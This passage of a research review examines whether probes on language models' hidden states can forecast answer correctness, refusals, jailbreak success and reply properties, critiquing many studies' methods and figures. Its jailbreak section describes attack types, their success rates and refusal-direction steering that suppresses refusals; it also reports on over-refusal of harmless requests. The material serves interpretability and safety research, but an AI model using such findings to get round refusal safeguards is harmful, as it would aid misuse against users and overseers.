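The forecast gets worse as the model reasons more. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes the signal harder to read from the state before generation, which is plausible because more of the outcome then depends on text not yet written. But the word-based model's forecast worsens by nearly as much, and on the AMC problems the probe's lead over it is about the same at low effort (0.16) as at high effort (0.15). Much of the decline therefore seems to come from a change in what is being predicted. When a model solves almost everything, the few remaining failures may be accidents that can't be predicted from any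 representation of the prompt.

The AUROC figures for high effort are also fragile, because a third of the average again comes from the 30 AIME problems, and the model failed only about two of them at that setting. A nonlinear probe scored 0.67 at medium effort and 0.76 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues take this as a sign that the signal survives in a nonlinear form, but on the AMC problems at high effort, their nonlinear probe's correlation fell to 0.11, well below the linear probe's.

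A probe can predict correctness well on technical tasks that don't involve long reasoning. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 on programming problems.

### Stored fact, confidence or difficulty

Mistral 7B correctly gave 1809 as Charles Darwin's year of birth, and the question had one of the highest probe scores in its dataset. The score may be high because the model had stored that fact. It may also be high because the model put nearly all its probability on one year, which would count as confidence even if the year were wrong. Or it may be high because nearly every language model can answer the question correctly, since so many texts mention Darwin.

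These explanations are hard to separate because they usually agree, but there are exceptions. A model might have memorized an obscure fact that most other models lack, or it might repeat a popular myth with full confidence. It can also succeed without favoring any one answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A model that picked numbers from that range at random would be right about three times in four, although its answers would differ from sample to sample.

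KEEN provides the best evidence that hidden states reflect stored facts. Its prompt contains only a name, so its scores can't depend on the difficulty of a particular question. When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 further on Wikipedia articles about certain names, KEEN's scores for those names rose, while scores for other names tended to fall. The names had not become more famous, so the change must have come from the model.

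Fame still explains some of KEEN's success. The number of Wikipedia page views had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32 with the accuracy of the models' answers, far below the probe's. But page views range from a handful to millions, and a linear correlation on the raw count suits such data poorly. When Gottesman and Geva took the logarithm and capped it, the correlation rose to 0.65 for one model on a second task, estimating the accuracy of generated biographies, nearly matching KEEN's 0.66. KEEN still had the higher correlation for every other model and setting.

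P(IK) depends on information in the prompt as well as on facts the model has stored. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% when asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. P(IK) rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. The classifier had learned to predict whether the model could produce the answer, and its predictions reflected the article even though its training questions had come without articles.

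If a probe only detects that a question is hard in general, another model's hidden states should work about as well. When Ji and colleagues used Mistral 7B's states to predict Llama 2's hallucinations, accuracy on four tasks fell by only about 1.5 to 4 points, so most of the signal was evidently common to both models. This shared signal could still include stored facts, because two models trained on similar web text will have learned many of the same ones.

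Kadavath and colleagues got around this overlap by using questions that only one of two models answered correctly. They trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training text. On the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. The model that answered correctly had the higher average in both groups, which would not happen if P(IK) tracked only general difficulty. So part of P(IK) is specific to the model, though the gaps are only about 0.05 and 0.07. They might be small partly because questions that only one of two similar models gets right tend to be borderline for both.

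Studies of mathematics problems and small models also found mixed results. Lugoloobi and colleagues had difficulty scores for AMC problems, estimated from students' results. A linear probe on the model's hidden states predicted difficulty for students better than it predicted the model's own success rate, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 and 0.40 to 0.64 respectively. Even so, probes trained on the model's success predicted its failures better than the student difficulty scores did, at every level of reasoning effort. Kazei found less model-specific information in Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state. In predicting whether answers would be right, the hidden state improved accuracy by 2.4 points over the best predictor based on the prompt, which is within the variation between test folds. On questions about obscure subjects, it was 2.5 points less accurate than that predictor.

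How well a question's wording predicts whether a model will answer correctly depends on the task. In *HARISSA* (2026), a study of running language models on local devices, a classifier given only the question text predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.74 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles, but only 0.53 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Harder puzzles often have visibly more steps or more objects to track, whereas two medical questions can look equally hard even when the model has learned the fact needed for only one of them. Good performance on MedQA would therefore be better evidence that a probe detects what the model knows than good performance on puzzles.

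The main evidence that the direction reflects confidence is the "I don't know" replies in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study, which scored lowest even though the prompt had pressed for a specific answer. If the direction reflected only right and wrong, there would be no obvious reason for these replies to score below wrong answers that the model attempted. But the training labels may have contributed to the low scores. These replies counted as wrong, so they pulled the average of the wrong class toward themselves, and the direction was fitted to point partly away from them. Refitting the direction without those replies would show how much of the pattern remains.

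On this evidence, a typical correctness score mostly reflects how hard the question is for language models in general and, to a lesser extent, what this model has learned and how sure it is. The proportions probably vary with the task and the size of the model, and no study here measures all three factors on the same questions.

### Why confident errors get high scores

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues looked at the questions with the most extreme scores in a dataset of famous people's birth years. Among Mistral 7B's wrong answers, many with high scores missed by only one or a few years. The examples they print fit this pattern less well. The model answered 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. For the painter Kazimir Malevich, it answered 1961 and the reference answer was 1962, but Malevich was born in the 1870s, so the reference must be wrong. They found the pattern by reading examples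 by hand, and nobody has reported how often it holds.

We would still expect this from a probe that reads confidence or familiarity. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to the correct year for one writer and 0.4 to the year before. For another writer, it gives 0.4 to the correct year and 0.5 to the year before. Greedy decoding gets the first answer right and the second wrong. But both names are familiar, and in both cases the model has narrowed the answer to two neighboring years, so a probe that reads either property will give the two questions nearly the same score. Separating them would require information about which year is correct, and a model with that information in usable form would probably have written the correct year.

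The same holds for a false fact that the model learned from its training text. Retrieving it may produce much the same hidden state as retrieving a true one, because the error is a mismatch between the stored fact and the world. Kazei argues more generally that a model doesn't need to represent whether its output matches reality, whereas refusing is something the model itself does. Unanswerable questions are different because the passage is in the prompt, so the model can in principle detect that the answer is missing.

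P(IK) has a related weakness on math word problems. Kadavath and colleagues added hints to the problems, some with faulty reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Hints taken from unrelated problems lowered the score. Faulty hints produced lower scores than sound ones but still partly misled the classifier.

Grading adds to the problem with birth years. An answer that is one year off gets the same label as one that is a century off, although the closer answer reflects better information in the model. If the grader accepted answers within two years, many of these high-scoring errors would count as correct, and the probe's AUROC would probably rise without any change to the probe. Errors like Milne's would remain, as would confident answers based on false information the model had learned.

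## Can a probe tell in advance whether the model will refuse or be jailbroken?

Refusal should be easier to predict than correctness, because it depends only on what the model does. Hidden states at the last prompt token differ clearly between requests the model will refuse and those it will answer. It is harder to predict whether a jailbreak (a prompt built to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse) will succeed, particularly if the probe's training data contained no attacks of that type. The literature on both is confusing, because many probes described as detecting refusal or jailbreaks were trained only on labels for whether the request was harmful.

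### Harmful requests and refused requests

A request's harmfulness label is the same for every model, but its refusal label depends on how a particular model replies. The invented counts in the table, for 1,000 prompts, show how the two labels can differ.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | 450 (intended refusal) | 50 (harmful compliance) |
| **Harmless request** | 40 (over-refusal) | 460 (ordinary help) |

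Suppose a probe detects harmful requests perfectly, and someone uses it to forecast refusal. Its forecasts will be correct for 910 of the 1,000 prompts, with an AUROC of 0.91. But they will be wrong for all 50 harmful requests that the model answers and all 40 harmless ones that it refuses. Those 90 prompts are the only ones where a refusal forecast could be more accurate than simply judging whether the request is harmful.

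This problem is easy to miss because common training data contain few such prompts. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that three chat models refused 96 to 100% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set. Chat models also answer nearly all the everyday instructions in Alpaca, the usual source of harmless prompts. A probe trained on these two datasets therefore gets almost the same labels whether its target is harm or refusal, and it could learn either one, or anything else that distinguishes the datasets.

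Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, showed how much such probes depend on their training datasets. They trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests using the last layer's state at the last token. On unseen prompts from the same datasets, the probes' accuracy was above 98%, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%. The probes did much worse on new datasets. One trained on Llama 3.1 8B's states was 99.5% accurate on prompts from the training datasets but detected only 29% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench test set.

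The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama 3.1 8B probe trained on AdvBench and Alpaca classified only 20.6% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probe classified 96% as harmless. The probe had evidently learned how harmful requests in that dataset tend to be worded.

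The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which contain alarming words, as in "How to kill a Python process". Models sometimes refuse such questions, so some of these flags may have correctly predicted refusals. Wang and colleagues labeled the requests, not the replies, so their results don't show whether this happened. This explanation is implausible for the rewritten prompts, however, because a model is unlikely to refuse a question about bread.

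### The refusal direction

Refusal is easy to read at the last prompt token partly because refusals tend to start the same way. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, reports that Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to harmful requests, while the most probable first token for harmless requests was "Here", at 0.26. The model computes these probabilities from the final layer's state at the last prompt token, so a probe on that state can do well just by detecting that the reply will begin with "I".

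Many papers measure this signal with a vector called the refusal direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed it for 13 chat models from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. For each layer and each template token after the instruction, they subtracted the mean hidden state for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones. They then chose the difference vector that best controlled refusal when added to or removed from the model's states, while changing other behavior little. One can use this vector as a linear probe, treating a higher score as a sign that the model will refuse.

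The vector's effect on behavior is good evidence that it is related to refusal, even though the labels recorded only harm. But that effect doesn't show whether the vector can predict which harmful requests a model will answer. Adding a vector can cause refusals even if the natural differences along it are too small or noisy to distinguish a harmful request the model will refuse from one it will answer.

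Researchers still often compute the refusal direction from harm labels. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, uses the last-token states of 450 AdvBench prompts and 450 Alpaca prompts. But the direction responds to more than a request's subject. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares open-ended and multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, the states for refused open-ended questions pointed more strongly along the refusal direction than those for multiple-choice questions. In Qwen3-8B the order was the same, but the difference was close to zero and there were few refusals to compare.

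There may also be several refusal directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models along 11 of them and used a judge model to sort the refusals by stated reason, such as the model's inability to act. The most common reason varied with the direction. A forecast based on one direction might work better for some kinds of refusal than for others, although the steering experiments don't test this.

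### One token for harm, another for refusal

Zhao and colleagues found a way to separate the two signals by comparing two token positions. They collected prompts from all four cells of the table for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. At each position and layer, they averaged the states of refused harmful requests and the states of answered harmless ones. They then scored the remaining two groups by which average their states were closer to:

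s(h) = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

A positive score means that the prompt's state is closer to those of refused harmful requests. At the last token of the user's instruction, average scores were mostly positive for harmful requests that the model answered and mostly negative for harmless requests that it refused, so the states grouped by harmfulness. At the last token of the chat template, the signs were reversed, so the states grouped by refusal. In Llama 2, this grouping appeared only in the later layers.

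Removing the template tokens lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. The models seem to complete part of the computation behind a refusal only after the user's text ends. The last template token is therefore the place to probe for forecasting refusal, and the last token of the instruction is worth trying for detecting harmful requests.

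These results are averages over groups, so they don't show how often a forecast for a single prompt would be right. On unseen prompts, the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the refusal direction averaged 0.57 for refused requests and −0.14 for answered ones. The gap is wide, but a forecast's accuracy also depends on how much individual prompts vary.

Some of the answered requests that Zhao and colleagues counted as harmful may not have been. The models refused almost everything in two of the datasets, so the researchers also used SORRY-Bench, which covers a wider range of requests. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) classifies only 296 of 390 SORRY-Bench requests as clearly harmful. Mislabeling would help explain why the answered requests resembled harmless ones at the last template token, but not why they resembled harmful ones at the end of the instruction.

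Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two signals have different effects. They computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between these directions was only about 0.1. They then asked the model in each prompt whether the request could cause harm, and required it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

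This supports the idea that the directions represent different things, but the comparison isn't quite even. The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all tokens because the refusal direction had little effect otherwise. Adding the refusal direction at the end of the prompt might make the model more likely to answer "No" whatever it had computed about harm.

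The refusal signal also varied less from topic to topic. Zhao and colleagues computed separate refusal and harmfulness directions for different categories of harm in Qwen2. The refusal direction for a category covering hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the refusal directions for the other categories. The equivalent average for the harmfulness direction was 0.6. This is some reason to expect refusal probes to work better than harmfulness probes on topics missing from their training data.

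In principle, the separation could also show whether a model that answered a harmful request failed to represent the harm or represented it and answered anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these cases for encoded prompts. The researchers tried to distinguish them with a probe, but withdrew the attempt and now list it among their study's defects.

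### Harmless requests that the model refuses

Over-refusal is a good test of a refusal probe, because a probe that detects only harm will miss it. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied over-refusal in Llama 3.1 8B using legitimate tasks, such as translating or judging the sentiment of a sentence that sounds dangerous. They computed one direction from answered harmless prompts to refused harmful ones, and another from answered harmless prompts to refused harmless ones.

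The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.41 at layer 17. This is weak evidence for a shared refusal signal, because both directions start from the same average, which can make them similar by itself. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine similarity would be 0.5 even if the two kinds of refusal had nothing in common.

The over-refused prompts were mixed in with answered prompts for the same task, and the direction from answered to refused differed from task to task. Maskey and colleagues measured the grouping with silhouette scores, which are near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are tight and far apart. Grouping by task scored 0.45, while grouping by behavior within a task scored only 0.17. A probe for over-refusal may therefore need training examples from each task it has to cover.

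This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that refused harmless prompts are closer to refused harmful requests. But their score compares each prompt with only two averages, so it can't show whether the prompt is even closer to a third group. Their prompts were also mostly plain questions, whereas Maskey and colleagues varied the task, which changes the state far more than refusal does. The two studies may also have used different token positions. Maskey and colleagues took the state at the final token "when the model produces a refusal or compliant response", which could mean the end of the prompt or a token in the reply.

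Maskey and colleagues' probe for separating over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests was almost perfect from the first layers. They suspect that it relied on wording, since the two groups came from different datasets. That seems right, because the model has done little processing by then. Their probe for whether the model would refuse a harmless task improved more gradually and peaked in the middle layers, which is harder to explain by wording alone.

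Requests with graded levels of harm would allow a cleaner test. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses 300 requests at five levels, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and a third of them are borderline. In the study, models predict their own refusals, but the same requests would suit a probe. Harmfulness is roughly constant within each level, so a probe that can separate refused from answered requests at the same level must be using something other than harmfulness.

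### Whether a jailbreak will succeed

A model can fail to refuse without having been jailbroken. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* counts a reply as harmful compliance if it contains usable help, even when it also contains a warning. A reply counts as a refusal only if it withholds such help through an explicit refusal or a safe redirection. Some replies, such as those that repeat themselves endlessly, fit neither category. The two rates can therefore add up to less than 100%, and counting every predicted non-refusal as a jailbreak will overstate the number of jailbreaks.

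Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, forecast harmful replies by combining two small neural networks. One estimates whether the request is harmful, and the other estimates whether the model will comply if it is:

P(harmful reply) = P(harmful request) × P(compliance, given a harmful request)

If a request has a 0.9 chance of being harmful and the model has a 0.2 chance of complying, the score is their product, 0.18. If the chance of compliance rises to 0.8, the score is 0.72. A harmless request gets a low score no matter how likely the model is to answer it. Han and colleagues report an F1 score above 90% for predicting unsafe replies before generation, mainly from tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They chose two networks because the boundary between safe and harmful requests was nearly perpendicular to the boundary between refusal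 and compliance in the later layers. However, they saw this in a two-dimensional projection, where angles can differ from those in the full space, and the plot left out harmless requests that the model refused.

Other detectors only recognize whether a prompt is an attack. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trains a classifier on jailbreak and benign prompts, without using the model's replies as labels. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness signal at the last instruction token. Depending on the model, it recognized 91 to 100% of attacks that used adversarial suffixes, 42 to 75% of those that used persuasion, and 54 to 100% of those that used prompt templates. But every attack in that test had succeeded, so the results don't show whether the hidden state differs between successful and failed attacks.

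Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether probes can predict if a jailbreak attempt will succeed. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and tried the resulting prompts, more than 10,000 in all, on five open models. The HarmBench grader, a language model, marked an attempt as successful if the reply fulfilled the request, even with caveats, but not if it was vague or incoherent. They balanced the data so that half the attempts were successes, and trained the probes on 80% of them. Each probe received only the state at the final prompt token, either from one layer or averaged over all layers.

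They compared logistic regression with two nonlinear probes: a small transformer and a network with one hidden layer of eight units. The differences in accuracy were modest. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and how accurate the probes with averaged layers were on attack types seen in training.

| Model | Median success rate of an attack | Highest success rate | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
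| Gemma 7B | 4% | 35% | at least 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 40% | over 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2% | 14% | over 80% |
| Ministral 8B | 26% | over 90% | over 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | over 60% | at least 70% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the probes clearly detected some signal, but they may have learned mainly which attacks tend to work. Suppose one attack succeeds 40% of the time and another 4%, with 1,000 attempts each. A balanced dataset would keep all 440 successes and 440 of the 1,560 failures. A probe that only recognized the attack, and always predicted success for the first and failure for the second, would be right about 76% of the time, even though it couldn't distinguish the first attack's successes from its failures.

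The probes' results on new attack types are consistent with this explanation. For each of the ten most successful attacks, Kirch and colleagues trained probes on the other nine and tested them on that one. Average accuracy was typically under 70%, and only a few probes exceeded 80%. Both linear and nonlinear probes often scored below chance. Accuracy well below chance suggests that a feature linked to success in the training attacks was linked to failure in the new one.

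Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks succeed through different features of the prompt. That may be true, but their probes could also have failed on other attacks because they learned to recognize which attack was used, which was an easier way to fit the training data. Training on successes and failures of a single attack would remove that shortcut. If a probe trained this way also worked on other attacks, that would strengthen the case for a shared signal.

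Ministral's probes were the exception, with consistently higher accuracy on the attacks left out. Ministral was also the only model without explicit safety training, and attacks on it succeeded far more often. If the lack of safety training is why its probes transferred better, forecasts for new attacks may be least reliable on the models with the most safety training. All five models date from 2024 and have at most about 8 billion parameters, so results could differ for newer models with more extensive safety training.

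## How far ahead of the text does the signal reach?

The model uses the final layer's state at the last prompt token to choose only the next token, but the outcomes in the previous sections may not become clear until hundreds of tokens later. How far ahead a probe can predict depends on what it is predicting. Exact words are hard to predict more than two or three tokens ahead. Probes can often predict a refusal or a reply's rough length before the reply starts, but they usually can't predict the result of a multi-step calculation until the model has almost written it. The range also depends on which prompt position and layer the hidden state comes from.

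### The next few tokens

After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a language model will probably write "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to produce "New", but it might also contain "York" and "City". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for such later tokens in the hidden states of GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters. They took the hidden state at one token and one layer, inserted it at the end of an unrelated prompt, and let the model continue. This worked best when the prompt consisted of ten vectors trained to bring out the later tokens.

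This method recovered the second token ahead just over 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only counts of token pairs. Accuracy barely fell for the fourth token ahead, to 46.9%, but the researchers gave the model the tokens in between. When it had to produce "City", for example, it already had "New York" in its input. The result therefore measures how much one hidden state helps when the intervening text is known. Predicting four tokens from the state alone is much harder.

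Pal and colleagues also trained linear models that received only the hidden state. At the layer where the trained prompt did best, these models got the second token right about a quarter of the time. The test used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the text was more predictable than usual. Even among these positions, the trained prompt's accuracy on the second token ranged from 26% where the model was least confident to 95% where it was most confident. A hidden state seems to carry information furthest ahead in stock phrases, where there is little doubt about what comes next.

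Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tried the harder task of predicting later tokens without the intervening text, using newer models that write out their reasoning, including Qwen3-32B. Their probe, Tele-Lens, transforms one hidden state with a small network and then uses the model's own output step to score every token in the vocabulary. The correct token was among its five highest-scoring tokens more than half the time only for the next two tokens.

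### Properties of the whole reply

Broader properties can be predicted much further ahead. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small neural networks on the hidden states of prompts to forecast six properties of the reply:

- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which animal would appear in the next sentence of a story
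- which option the model would choose after a one-sentence explanation
- whether its answer to a difficult multiple-choice question would be correct
- whether it would take the factually correct side on a claim

The study tested four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and the base models they were trained from. The probe's forecasts of reply length and step count correlated strongly with the actual values for the chat models and less strongly for the base models. Its other four forecasts beat chance for both kinds of model. The chat models' own estimates of their reply length were far worse than the probe's, and the base models' estimates barely correlated with the actual length.

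Dong and colleagues call this "response planning" and count any forecast clearly better than chance as evidence for it. This is a weak standard, because a request for an essay gets a longer reply than a request for the name of a capital city, and a probe can detect that difference even if the model hasn't planned anything. Dong and colleagues say their results don't settle whether the model uses this information when it writes.

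Dong and colleagues also applied the probes partway through the replies. For the story animal and for correctness, accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end. They suggest that the model starts with an outline, then concentrates on local wording, and finally has enough text for the outcome to be clear. But they trained these probes on states from the prompt and didn't retrain them for later positions, so a simpler explanation for the dip might be that the same information takes a different form in the middle of a reply.

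Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used a linear probe to predict which multiple-choice option Llama 3.1 8B would select after writing an explanation. The probe used the hidden state at the last prompt token, a colon, after layer 18 of 32. On ARC, a set of school science questions, 88% of the probe's forecasts matched the model's eventual choice, a measure they call "consistency". Consistency was much lower on harder or less familiar sets such as MedMCQA, which consists of medical exam questions. This may be because the model can often answer a school science question without the explanation.

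To make the forecasts more reliable, Ashok and May had the probe give one only when its confidence passed a cutoff set on separate data. Coverage, the share of cases in which it gave a forecast, then varied widely. They tested abstention by prompting the model to reason briefly and then either answer or decline. With consistency above 90%, the probe covered:

| Dataset | What the model should decline | Coverage |
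|---|---|---|
| KnownUnknown | unanswerable questions | over 15% |
| SelfAware | unanswerable questions | 44% |
| WildJailbreak | malicious requests | 83% |

WildJailbreak probably has the highest coverage because the prompt told the model to refuse malicious requests. Its abstention label therefore nearly matches whether the request is malicious, which can be predicted well from hidden states. Whether a question has an answer is often less obvious. Consistency, like any accuracy figure, also depends on how common each outcome is.

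Other behaviors were harder to forecast. Ashok and May asked the model for either three bullet points or a JSON record (structured text with named fields) and trained probes to forecast whether it would follow the format. For JSON, the harder of the two, the probe covered at least 8% of cases on two of three datasets and made no forecasts on the third. Where it did make forecasts, its consistency was at least 84%. For low-confidence replies, coverage was typically only about 4%.

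Forecasts of whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong were close to random. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can't detect an error the model itself can't recognize. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dong and colleagues predicted correctness better than chance on MedMCQA and the harder ARC questions. They used nonlinear probes and searched over layers, which might account for the difference. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, however, predicted correctness on trivia questions with linear probes.

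Ashok and May found that the probe's consistency fell only slightly as outputs got longer. The correlation was −0.061, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in consistency. Length itself might not be the cause, since harder questions may lead to longer explanations. Prompt length had almost no correlation with consistency (−0.004).

### Answers that the model has to work out

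Even a final answer that is a single digit or letter may not be readable at the end of the prompt. The clearest evidence comes from *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), which used small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model writes out that B is 5 and then that A is 6. The researchers trained linear probes to read each variable's value at every token and layer. In an early version of the study, a probe could read B before the chain of thought with 99.7% accuracy, but A with only 54.7%. They concluded that models solve the simple parts of a problem while reading it.

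The published version, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. The table shows its results for Qwen2.5-7B at the best layer and token position in each part of the text.

| Problem | Value | Additions needed | Accuracy before the chain of thought | Accuracy during it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
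| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | A | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

The numbers, letters and signs varied from problem to problem. On the two-step problem, the best accuracy for A before the chain of thought ranged from 17.8% to 26.0% across nine models, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits.

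The reversal probably came from a change in how the researchers split the data. In the published version, an expression such as 2 + 3 never appears in both the training and test problems. The earlier version doesn't mention this precaution. Only 110 additions and subtractions of two digits give a single-digit result, so in a training set of 10,000 problems, as in the published version, each would appear about 90 times if they were equally common. If the test problems reused these expressions, a probe could score well by memorizing that 2 + 3 goes with 5, even if the model had never added the numbers.

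The accuracy of about 50% for B suggests that the model may still do some single-step sums while reading. To test whether it uses the results, Kudo and colleagues replaced hidden states with ones from a different problem. Replacing states in the written steps often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while replacing states in the prompt had little effect. But they kept the text of the written steps fixed, so the model could recompute or copy each result from that text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't need an answer computed in advance, but weaker evidence that no such answer existed.

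Xu and colleagues found the same pattern on Parity, a task in which the model has to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. As the model counted through the sequence, the probe's forecast of the final answer stayed near 50% and passed 90% only after the last digit. The probe's forecasts were also near random at the start of two other tasks, deciding whether two points lie on the same loop and finding the last digit of a maximum sum.

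Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, followed the signal token by token. Their synthetic task asks a model to reason its way to one of several candidates, and Qwen3.5-4B chose the correct one 98.7% of the time. On its correct attempts, the probe's accuracy for the final answer was as follows:

| Position | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 17.8% (chance is 18.0%) |
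| 16 tokens before the conclusion names the answer | 18.2% |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |

Even the late rise might not show the model settling on an answer, because a strong signal just before a name appears can simply reflect the name the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon also looked at the token just before the reasoning first mentions a wrong candidate, in cases where it hadn't yet named the right one. A probe trained to predict the next candidate mentioned was right 96.6% of the time at that token, while one trained to predict the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time.

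A behavioral test supports the same conclusion. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters answer grade-school math problems after writing only the first step of their reasoning. On problems they eventually solved, the models answered correctly at that point less than 5% of the time. This test uses no probe, so the poor early forecasts can't all be due to probes that are too simple to find the answer.

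The final answer tends to be readable earlier when a question mainly requires recall. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, probes predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy began near chance and rose gradually as the models reasoned. Han, Kim and Jeon also found the final answer easy to read while Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, unlike in their synthetic task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that a probe just before the chain of thought can predict some yes-or-no answers. Kudo and colleagues point out that many such questions need only factual or commonsense knowledge.

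The same question can require recall from one model and reasoning from another. When Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 models on MMLU-Redux, a probe could read the largest model's answer almost immediately. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Ashok and May also found that forecasts were better for larger Llama models, in a range from 3 to 70 billion parameters. These comparisons suggest that, on a fixed set of questions, forecasts will reach further ahead as models get larger, though people may give larger models harder questions.

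In *Reasoning Theater*, the successful probes combined states from all the reasoning tokens available so far, while linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance. Boppana and colleagues suggest that no single token consistently contains the answer at arbitrary points in a long chain of reasoning. This is a concern for anyone using only the last prompt token, but it doesn't rule out a probe trained specifically for the end of the prompt. That probe's task is easier because the position never changes.

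### Why the outcome can be clear when the wording isn't

Suppose a model refuses a certain request in 95% of samples, and one refusal is 50 tokens long, with each token having a probability of 0.8 when the model wrote it. The probability of that exact text is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. The model could have opened with an apology, given a different reason or offered a different alternative. Forecasting a refusal doesn't require predicting which one the model will write, because the probabilities of all possible refusals add up to 0.95.

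The request also stays in the model's context for the whole reply, so whatever makes refusal likely at the first token can keep affecting later tokens through attention. But small choices of wording change which words are likely next, so uncertainty about the exact text accumulates.

Greedy decoding removes the randomness, so the prompt determines every word of the reply, at least in principle. But finding the fiftieth word still takes 50 passes through the model. A probe uses the result of only one pass and adds very little computation. So the prompt can determine an outcome that a probe can't read from the hidden state.

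Parity shows that a broad target can be hard to predict, even though its answer has only two possible values, fewer than the next word has. Suppose a sequence has 20 digits, and each has a 50% chance of being the digit that is counted. After 19 digits, a guess about whether the final count is even still has a 50% chance of being right, because the last digit can reverse the answer. The model therefore can't form a rough version of the answer early. It often can for a refusal, because a general impression of the request is often enough.

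A probe could predict success without being able to read the answer, because a model may have a good chance of working out an answer that it doesn't yet have. In the two-step arithmetic problem, the models were almost always correct, so forecasting success was easy, but the best probe before the chain of thought read A correctly only about a fifth of the time. In Afzal and colleagues' mathematics results, the probe likewise forecast success on problems that the model usually couldn't answer directly. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that a signal of whether the solution will be correct appears within the first few reasoning tokens and remains stable after balancing the problems by difficulty.

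### How far back in the prompt

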